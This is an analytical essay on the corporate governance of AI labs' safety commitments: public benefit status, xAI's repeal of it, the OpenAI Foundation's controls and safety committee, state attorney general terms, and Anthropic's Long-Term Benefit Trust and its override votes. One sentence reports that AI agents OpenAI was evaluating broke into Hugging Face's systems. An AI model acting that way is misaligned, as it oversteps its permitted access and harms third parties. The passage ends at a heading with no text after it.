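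The main objection to the public benefit corporation is that it allows a company to protect the public without requiring it to. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the benefit becomes costly. There is little precedent, because the public benefit corporations that have listed before, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, and a mistake by an eyewear company doesn't endanger the public. Reporting adds little pressure, since Delaware requires a statement on the public benefit only every two years and only to stockholders.

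### How a company gives up the status

Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to delete its public benefit clause or merge into an ordinary company. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists the section of the older code on votes for certain amendments and mergers. These changes now follow ordinary corporate law, so the board proposes the change and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it, unless the company's charter requires more.

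Under the two-thirds rule, Larkspur's founders could have kept the status by themselves after the third funding round, because everyone else had only 59% of the votes. Under the present rule, the investors could end it with the votes of a few employees. The founders would still have some protection if they controlled the board, since the board has to propose the amendment.

Companies liked the change because it made becoming a public benefit corporation equally easy. Veeva Systems, a software company listed since 2013, converted in 2021. A lab that wants a more durable commitment can write the old two-thirds threshold, or a higher one, into its charter while its founders have the votes.

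A charter can be amended with very little notice. A Delaware company has to give stockholders at least ten days' notice of a meeting, but in a private company the holders of enough votes can usually approve the amendment by written consent and tell the others afterwards. The amended charter is then on file with the state, but someone has to think to look for it.

A company can drop its benefit status long before the public finds out, as Musk's AI company, xAI, did. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law would require an outsider to assess the company's performance each year and the company to publish a report. xAI repealed the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's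 *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on state records that CNBC found. Musk was then suing OpenAI over its own turn towards profit. CNBC broke the story in August 2025, some 15 months after the repeal.

Nevada still required a two-thirds shareholder vote to drop benefit corporation status, a rule Delaware had abandoned, but the requirement apparently made no difference at xAI. A high threshold protects a minority that objects, and no large xAI shareholder is known to have objected. Later that May, the company announced a $6 billion funding round. No published evidence shows that investors asked xAI to drop the status, although the timing raises the suspicion that they wanted it gone. Outsiders who had relied on the status had no vote on the change, received no notice of it and had no legal claim over it.

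### The OpenAI Foundation's rights over directors

The OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit company through shares called Class N common stock. These shares give the Foundation the power to remove the company's directors and the "sole power and authority" to appoint them, in the words of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI signed the memorandum the day before it completed its recapitalisation. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.

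Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports from the company's charter that removal takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and that these other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the holdings of October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, they would have needed about 90% of the votes the Foundation did not hold, which was impossible without Microsoft. Even if they had succeeded, the Foundation would have filled the empty seats. New funding rounds that diluted the Foundation's 26% stake would weaken its ability to block removals, but its right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of the stake.

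The Foundation must also give prior written approval before the company can:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors;
- amend its charter or bylaws, including by merger, in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

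The reference to mergers closes the gap that made Benchmark lose its case against Juniper. Delaware's code closes another gap by forbidding a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation. OpenAI therefore could not end the Foundation's control by merging the Foundation with the public benefit corporation.

In May 2025, while OpenAI was still revising its plans, Not For Private Gain objected that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the charter created one. The final charter creates that duty only for "safety and security issues", where directors must consider nothing but the mission and disregard stockholders' "pecuniary interests". On other matters, such as lobbying or pricing, they have the usual, much less strict duty to balance the mission against profit.

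### The safety committee

The Foundation exercises its power over individual models through its Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum, the committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the directors' papers.

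The best evidence that this works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He reported no pushback. None of the other forms has produced comparable public evidence of someone outside management slowing a release. Kolter did not say which models he meant or what worried the committee, so we can't tell whether the delays were costly.

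The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, so Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen overstated the case when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) on the ground that it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's testimony has since weakened his claim further. The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the for-profit's. A director who sits on both has to approve a product in one role and police it in the other.

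OpenAI promised a second director of this kind within a year of the recapitalisation. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline. The group also found no sign that the committee had any staff of its own. It cited testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the for-profit is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not reveal whether the committee had known about the earlier failures that led to the attack.

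The Foundation also has money at stake. It will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the committee to favour speed. The committee is not allowed to consider stockholders' profit, but its members could tell themselves that a richer Foundation would do more good.

OpenAI could also narrow the committee's role without amending anything. It has not published its definition of a "safety and security" issue or the September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. If the company treated a military contract or a change in how it monitors its models as an ordinary business matter, the committee might never vote on it, and outsiders would not know that the committee's role had narrowed.

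### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Charities usually have no owners to sue them, so states give their attorneys general that job. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. In OpenAI's case, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, each agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for largely matching commitments, including the Foundation's rights over directors, the mission-only rule and the committee's powers.

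Most of these terms require OpenAI to notify an official before a change. They do not require the official's consent.

| Change | Who must agree | Notice to California's attorney general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the company's mission | The Foundation | 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Reduce the Foundation's right to appoint directors | The Foundation | 21 days before it consents |
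| Transfer control of the company | The Foundation | 21 days before it consents |
| Materially change the safety committee's authority | The Foundation | In advance, with no set period |
| Amend the contract behind the committee's approval right | The Foundation and the company | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| Rewrite the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, perhaps with the committee's approval | None specified |
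| End the memorandum itself | OpenAI and the attorney general | The attorney general must consent in writing |

Three weeks' notice gives California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enough time to ask a court to stop a transaction, which is far easier than reversing one. The three weeks do not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He can also enforce the terms as an agreement in the San Francisco Superior Court, without having to show that the Foundation's directors breached their general duties. Delaware's published summary includes a promise of "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance".

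The terms have gaps. The Foundation's board alone decides whether the Foundation gives up its Class N stock, and the Foundation would lose most of its rights by doing so. Surrendering the stock would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice, but the memorandum does not explicitly list it. The list also does not clearly cover an amendment that deleted the mission-only rule but left the mission's wording alone. Such an amendment would still need the Foundation's approval, and it would violate a term of the memorandum, so the attorney general could sue if he found out.

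All of this depends on officials who want to use their powers. The memorandum "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties", so OpenAI cannot end it alone. But California elects its attorney general, and a future one could agree to end it without asking the legislature. Users, employees and rival labs have no right to enforce the memorandum. Even so, these terms are unusual among labs' promises because they give a public official advance warning, money for experts and a named court.

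### Founders with a majority of the votes

If most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments would chiefly protect managers from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Founders can get that protection more directly by keeping shares with extra votes.

Suppose Larkspur's founders had given their 8 million shares ten votes each at the start. After the third round they would still own 41.0% of the company, but would hold 87% of the votes (80 million of 91.5 million). Larkspur could sell another 68 million ordinary shares, three and a half times as many as it has now, before the founders lost their voting majority. Anthropic's charter fixes the Class F share at 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares the company sells.

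When founders hold a majority of this kind, investors cannot take over in the usual ways. They cannot elect a new board to delete a safety promise, and they need the founders' votes to amend the charter, including to remove the founders' extra votes. Contractual vetoes and suppliers' leverage remain, but shareholders cannot remove the people in charge after a bad quarter or through a hostile campaign. Defenders of founder control would add that founders often care about more than money. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they would personally gain by cutting corners.

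The same votes allow the founders to drop the promise without persuading the other shareholders, who can generally sue a controlling founder for enriching himself at their expense but not for losing interest in safety. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was never legally binding. When the company dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still held just over half of the parent company's votes through shares with ten votes each. There is no public sign that they used those votes to object. xAI gave up its benefit status while its founder was firmly in charge.

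Founder control protects a commitment from investors only while the founders believe in it, and their belief may change with age, rivalry or a falling-out. At Anthropic, seven people share the Class F vote through one company, so a disagreement among them could matter as much as any outside pressure. The founders' 50.1% would meet Delaware's default threshold for ending the company's public benefit status. But the board would first have to propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the board.

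| Form of commitment | Who can undo it | By what vote | After what notice | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published framework, with no statute behind it | Management or the board | A board majority at most | None, unless the lab has promised it | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Published framework under SB 53 or, from 2027, the RAISE Act | The lab can weaken the text; only lawmakers or courts can remove the duty to follow it | A board majority at most, for the text | Publication with reasons within 30 days of a material change | The state attorney general |
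| Delaware public benefit status | The board and the stockholders together | Board resolution and a majority of outstanding votes, unless the charter requires more | Ten days before a meeting; often none before a written consent | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2m worth if that is less and the company is listed |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | The Foundation's board, with the company's board and stockholders for a charter change | Normally a majority of the Foundation's directors | 21 days to California for listed changes; advance notice to Delaware | The Foundation and the two attorneys general |
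| OpenAI's memorandum with California | OpenAI and the attorney general together | No public or stockholder vote | None to the public | The attorney general, in San Francisco |
| Founders' high-vote shares | The founders, with the board if the charter must change | The founders' own votes | None for a policy; the usual stockholder notice for a charter change | The founders; other stockholders mainly in cases of self-dealing |

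## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from private rounds to public listing

Anthropic's founders hold most of the general vote, but the power to choose most of the board belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, and they own no equity in the company. How well the trust can protect a safety commitment depends on who picks the trustees, how many directors they actually elect, and who can take their powers away.

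### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its Series A round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company and its lawyers had time to look for weaknesses and redesign it. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the new trust.

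Anthropic justified the trust by arguing that AI might do unusually large harm to the general public, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the public has no contract with the company through which to bargain over that harm. Public benefit status lets directors take the harm into account, but they have little personal reason to do so because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore gave the trust, which has no interest in profit, stock that lets it elect directors.

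In that round, Series C and later investors also gained the right to elect their own director, the seat that ended with the listing.

The company intended the trust for rare, extreme situations and did not expect it to interfere in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. One of its examples was making sure that executives have a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even when a rival might release first.

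### Class T stock and the trustees

The holder of Class T stock can elect and remove a fixed number of directors but has no vote on general matters. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. The trust kept the same control of the class because it owned all the shares before and after. The share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg.

The trust is legally a "purpose trust". An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, but a purpose trust has only a goal, so its founding agreement has to give someone else the right to enforce it. The trust's agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). John Morley of Yale Law School and his co-authors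 on the article helped design the trust.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman worried that Anthropic or its stockholders could use this right to undermine the trust. A more innocent reading is that they can sue only if the trustees break the trust's own rules, which would be normal for this kind of trust. Even so, Anthropic and its stockholders can sue the trustees who are supposed to limit their power.

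Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner reports that they appoint new trustees by majority vote and must tell the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. Outsiders therefore can't easily put their own people on the trust, but three trustees who agree could replace the rest within a year.

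The first trustees were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the global development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a group of charitable projects

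Of the original trustees, only Shah remained when Anthropic listed. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and that Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant.

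The vacant seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But a ban on owning equity doesn't remove every financial interest if trustees can move into senior jobs at the company. A rule barring former trustees from working there for a few years would close that gap.

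### What the trust learns in advance

Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps. Under the charter described in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he was unsure what the downsides would be for the company. In the September 2026 charter, loops found that Anthropic must also notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

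Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block major decisions. The charter terms that Stein-Perlman and loops describe require notice of those decisions but don't mention a veto, so the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect. Five days' notice is enough time to call those directors and perhaps replace one, but it is much less than the 21 days that California's attorney general gets before OpenAI's nonprofit gives up control.

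Trustees have other sources of information. Anthropic has consulted them on changes to its scaling policy and, before releasing a model, sent them its reports on the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards.

### How fundraising brought the trust's majority forward

Anthropic phased in the trust's right to elect directors. In the final step, the charter gave the trust the right to elect a majority of the board on May 24, 2027, four years after the Series C round, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

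The $6 billion test came first. The trust gained the right to a majority in November 2024, so the board must have made its finding around March of that year. Founders normally lose control to investors as a company raises more money, but the investors who helped Anthropic reach $6 billion also brought forward, by two and a half years, the date when a body independent of them could choose most of the directors.

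The same date also determined when it became harder to override the trust. The voting threshold rose in November 2025, one year after the final step. Without the $6 billion, it would not have risen until May 2028.

The trust was slow to use its new rights.

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Its choices then on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 1 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 | Jay Kreps |
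| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps, Reed Hastings |
| February 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Chris Liddell |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan |

The trust announced its first director about eight months later than planned. In late 2025 the five directors were Kreps, Hastings, the investors' director Yasmin Razavi, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. The 2024 charter gave the common holders only one seat, so one of the Amodeis apparently held a seat that the trust could have filled.

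In the two years after November 2024, directors chosen by the trust were a majority of those serving for only a few weeks, between Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, 2026 and Kreps's resignation in May. The trustees may have taken their time to find good candidates, and they could have moved faster in an emergency. But a board can make an important decision in an afternoon, and for most of that period the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

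### The votes that could override the trust before the listing

Anthropic also gave stockholders a way to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, which it called a "failsafe". The company wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get around it, but thought that designs like this are rarely right the first time. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes.

Anthropic did not publish the votes required. Stein-Perlman found them in the charter, which set out two options. Both also required the support of 75% of the board.

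| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 | Who could block it from November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Route 1:** all voting shares together | 75% | 85% | Holders of more than 15% of the votes |
| **Route 2:** all three of these groups | | | |
| Voting common stock held by founders | Majority | 75% | Founders with more than 25% of it |
| Series A preferred | Majority | 50% | Holders of more than half of it |
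| Other voting preferred | Majority | 75% | Holders of more than 25% of it |
| **Both routes:** the board | 75% | 75% | Any two directors, on a board of five, six or seven |

Neither route counted the trust's own Class T stock or any non-voting preferred stock.

Someone who wanted to protect the trust had to be able to block both routes. Suppose that in a lab with these rules, founders hold 24% of the votes, employees 6%, Series A holders 10% and later investors 60%. Two of the later investors, Fund X and Fund Y, hold 20% and 12% of all the votes.

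| Acting alone | Can block Route 1? | Can block Route 2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders together (24%) | Yes | Yes |
| Series A holders together (10%) | No | Yes |
| Fund X (20%, a third of the later preferred) | Yes | Yes |
| Fund Y (12%, a fifth of the later preferred) | No | No |
| Employees together (6%) | No | No |

The founders, if united, could always block Route 2 no matter how much new funding rounds diluted them, because the test counted only their shares. If the seven co-founders had equal holdings, any two of them would have held more than a quarter of those shares and could have blocked it. They could lose their power to block Route 1, however. If new voting shares reduced the founders to 15% of the votes or less, everyone else could meet the 85% test without them.

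Series A also had a separate vote that later rounds could not dilute. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of AI safety work, led that round, and its documents contained the first version of the trust, which may explain the separate vote. Later investors had no such protection, and each new issue of voting preferred stock made it harder for an earlier holder to keep a quarter of the total.

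The board vote gave the trust the most direct protection. When the trust had chosen three of five directors, any two of those three could block an override. On a full board of seven, 75% means six votes, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to support a change that weakened the trust. Before the vote, the trust could also remove any director it expected to support the change.

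### How non-voting stock changed the calculation

Amazon and Google invested heavily in Anthropic through non-voting stock, so they had no direct say in whether to override the trust, and their shares didn't count toward the total used to calculate voting percentages. For an investor that holds only voting stock, its share of the votes is its share of the company divided by the fraction of shares that can vote. If 30% of shares are non-voting, such an investor with 10% of the company has 10 / 70, or 14.3%, of the votes.

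| Non-voting shares | Votes of an investor with 10% of the company | Stake needed to block the 85% route | Stake needed to pass it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% | More than 15.0% | 85.0% |
| 15% | 11.8% | More than 12.8% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 14.3% | More than 10.5% | 59.5% |
| 40% | 16.7% | More than 9.0% | 51.0% |

Non-voting stock thus reduced the share of the company needed either to block an override or to pass one. With 30% of the stock non-voting, holders of less than 60% of the company could have met a threshold that sounds close to unanimity. The investor with 10% of the company was just short of a veto, and would have had one if the non-voting portion had risen to 40%.

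Given these numbers, a funding round could also change how secure the trust was without changing its terms. If Anthropic had raised $10 billion by selling voting preferred stock, the new investors would have joined the groups that voted on the trust. Anthropic instead raised that sum from Google by selling non-voting stock, which did not change anyone's voting power.

### The case for the design and the doubts about it

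Morley and his co-authors said the failsafe protected stockholders if the trustees misused their power. Trustees don't face election, so a bad group could otherwise control the board indefinitely. They said the required vote rose over time because Anthropic would have more experience with the trust and more powerful technology would create an "increasing need for commitment". They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". Their account is the best public explanation of the reasoning, but they were defending their own work. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that helped design the trust, also appears on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement.

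Stein-Perlman first objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing how many votes it required and who held them. He later got the charter, which gave the required votes but not who held them. He thought the thresholds that applied until November 2025 were "pretty low", and could not assess the later ones without a list of voting shareholders. He found no major flaw in the charter, which he counted as a small point in its favour. He still expected most of the power over the trust to come from the trust agreement, which was private.

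The charter is also hard to interpret. Stein-Perlman noticed that one clause seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the holder of Class T for as long as the stock existed. Another let the stock exist until the trust chose to convert it. Together, the clauses would make the trust impossible to override under the charter. He thought this reading "seems crazy" and assumed he had misunderstood.

Two years later, loops reached much the same conclusion about the September 2026 charter. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes, and loops found nothing else in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Since Anthropic had acknowledged a failsafe, loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. If so, the trust could also have refused the changes listed in the table of thresholds above, and outsiders did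 not know what vote could remove its powers without its consent.

loops also raised a possibility that the thresholds don't address. The charter implied that the trust had signed the stockholders' voting agreement, another private contract, which might limit whom it could appoint. As late as October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz, the provisions governing the trust were still undisclosed.

Route 2 needed the support of three-quarters of the founders' voting stock, so investors could not use it without the founders. Investors could use Route 1 without the founders only if the founders held 15% of the votes or less. The published thresholds therefore protected the trust better against investors acting alone than against founders and investors acting together.

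### The share classes at the listing

The listing in November 2026 kept the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors and gave the founders a fixed 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share, held by a company called Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists the company's seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. A majority of the members decides how to cast the founders' vote, so any four of the seven can control it, and two could do so if only three members were left.

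If most of the members can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favor of a resolution, Class F does the same and the resolution passes with 60%. Public shareholders could therefore decide a vote while the founders were deadlocked. Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days, and ordinary shareholders' votes then decide the three general seats on the board.

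Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, so they cannot vote on any of this. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it may opt out of some requirements for independent directors, including those for the committee that nominates directors.

Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats, out of seven in total, requires additional approval. The trust can therefore count on filling only three seats by itself, and whoever holds the right of approval could keep the fourth empty. If the founders or a committee they influence hold that right, the trust's independent majority is weaker than "four of seven" suggests.

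### Class E and the new override

Class E, the employees' class, votes only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes it as voting on specified protections.

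Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that neither the founders nor the public shareholders can do so alone. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, had warned in its June headline of a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto". If Mowshowitz is right, that warning is out of date.

The 2025 thresholds can't carry over unchanged, because the preferred stock converted at the listing and no separate vote remains for Series A or other preferred stock. An 85% test of all votes would also work differently now, because Founder LLC would supply 50.1 percentage points and need 34.9 of the other 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders could supply some of those votes from the Class A shares they own personally.

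The exact majority required of Class E matters more than any of this arithmetic, because requiring half of the employees' votes would be a much weaker safeguard than requiring 85%. Readers can look for the figure in the prospectus's sections on governance and capital stock, which are referenced on its cover, and in any trust agreement among the exhibits.

Employees have mixed incentives in such a vote. Many chose Anthropic because of its stated mission, and they may understand a safety dispute better than any investor. But many also own stock that would lose value if the trust stopped a product, and management decides whom to hire and fire. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, nearly all the staff sided with him. Class E could let employees apply that kind of pressure through a formal vote.

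### Which investor rights ended

| Right | Before the listing | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred holders' own director | One of seven | Gone; the general vote elects three directors |
| Separate preferred votes on changing the trust | Series A and other voting preferred, under the published thresholds | Gone with the preferred stock |
| Extra shares if the company issued certain stock without the investor director's approval | Yes | Gone with the preferred stock |
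| General vote | In proportion to voting shares | All Class A holders share 49.9% |
| Suppliers' funding conditions and ownership limits | In contracts | Continue in contracts |

The investors' rights agreement may have ended in part. Investors' rights to receive company information and to buy into later rounds usually end at a public offering, while their right to have shares registered for sale continues. The filed agreement would show whether Anthropic used these terms.

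Investors thus lost their formal say over the trust when the founders strengthened theirs. In 2025, a financial investor who disliked the trust's directors could have tried to assemble a majority of the preferred stock, but since the listing, that investor has had to persuade the founders.

### How the trust could stop a release

If the trustees decided after reading a safety report that Anthropic should not release its next model, they couldn't order management to hold it back, because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus, according to Popular AI. They could advise executives and raise concerns with the directors.

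If management goes ahead, the board can forbid the release or replace the chief executive. Either step takes a simple majority, which the trust's four directors have if all four are serving and agree. They must use their own judgement, so some may side with management. The trustees could then remove those directors and elect others, although the approval requirement might delay one replacement. The founders could respond by asking employees to help them override the trust.

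Each step takes time, and the trustees would need to find directors willing to join a board during a dispute. The process is better suited to replacing leaders who have repeatedly ignored safety than to stopping a single launch planned for the following week.

### What the trust is known to have done

The trust has elected four directors and chosen its own new members. It also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, delayed a model or opposed management on anything important. By contrast, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified under oath that the committee twice asked for a delay.

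A lack of visible intervention by the trustees is hard to interpret. They may have influenced decisions in private, or management may have avoided proposals it expected them to oppose. They may also have had little effect. Minutes or testimony could distinguish between these possibilities, but the trust doesn't have to make public filings.

The trust's appointments offer some evidence about its priorities. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four directors it has elected became known as business executives: Kreps at the software company Confluent, Hastings at Netflix, Liddell as a finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, and Narasimhan at the drug company Novartis. Among the first trustees, only Christiano worked mainly on technical AI safety, and none of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had that background.

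Experienced executives may be better than researchers at running a board and more willing to dismiss a chief executive. Narasimhan has also worked for years in an industry where regulators can block a product's sale. But trustees and directors who can't assess a technical safety report themselves have to rely on someone else's judgement, and unless they hire their own advisers, that person will usually work for the management they are supposed to oversee.

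## Whether safety commitments survive later funding rounds

A lab's safety commitment can look secure when the lab makes it and still disappear a few funding rounds later. The pessimistic argument that this will usually happen has five premises:

1. Labs must keep raising money.
2. Each funding round reopens the contracts.
3. New investors gain rights that can block or undo safety commitments.
4. Investors want a commitment weakened once it becomes costly.
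5. They use their rights to get it weakened.

If all five are true, a commitment lasts only while keeping it requires little sacrifice. Charters and filings provide fairly good evidence about the money and the legal rights. The evidence about what investors want and whether they act on it is much weaker.

After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita predicted that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). His reason was that AI companies need such large cash investments.

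### Whether labs must keep raising money

OpenAI's history supports the first premise. It began as a nonprofit, found that it needed far more money than donors would give, and changed its structure several times to attract investors. Jesse Fried told Gioino (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026) that nobody chose the resulting arrangement as the best possible one, but that it was the best OpenAI could do given where it had started and how much money it needed.

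Anthropic is the best counterexample. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, the company still had most of the $141 billion it had raised. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can turn down an investor who asks for too much. Since its listing, it can also sell shares at the market price to buyers who don't negotiate terms.

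But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has committed to buy. He reads the filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic could probably pay for a smaller business with what it has, but it needs outside money to stay at the front of the field. Its need for that money therefore depends on how hard its rivals compete.

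The premise fits OpenAI better. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, but that by September it had delayed its plans. Until it lists, it will have to raise equity from investors who can bargain over terms.

### Whether a new round reopens the promise

Funding rounds reopen the charter and the investors' agreements, but this can strengthen a safety commitment. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the creation of the trust's stock to the close of the Series C round. The founders had something investors wanted, and they used the round to add a limit on investors' power.

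Some promises are also outside the documents that a funding round reopens. Investors can't renegotiate California's SB 53 or sign away OpenAI's memorandum with the state's attorney general. But a need for money can still put indirect pressure on such agreements. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms because its structure was lowering the price it could get in a listing.

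A lab can change a published safety policy more easily than any of these, and it doesn't have to wait for a funding round to do so. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from the last five months of that period. Focusing on funding rounds therefore understates the problem for this kind of commitment.

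### Who gains the power to undo a commitment

The clearest case of investors gaining such a power is OpenAI's 2024 round, which was conditional on the company removing its profit cap. The cap was only indirectly a safety commitment. OpenAI presented it as a way to raise money without letting the pursuit of profit override its mission, and it did not restrict any model.

At Anthropic, investors once shared in the power to override the trust. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, called this power a "kill switch" and expected it to work mostly without being used, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will back off before investors try. Investors could therefore have had a great deal of influence even if outsiders never saw an override.

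The listing moved that power towards the founders. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If that is right, any one founder can block its dissolution, even though four of the seven can decide how to cast the founders' general vote. The shareholder vote would add little protection if the founders' 50.1% counted towards the majority.

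Tallarita told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay an advanced model for a few months of extra tests. Mowshowitz had earlier reached a similar conclusion. On either account, outside investors who wanted to get rid of the trust would first have to persuade the founders, so the third premise is weaker for Anthropic after its listing than it was for OpenAI in 2024.

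### What investors did during the Pentagon dispute

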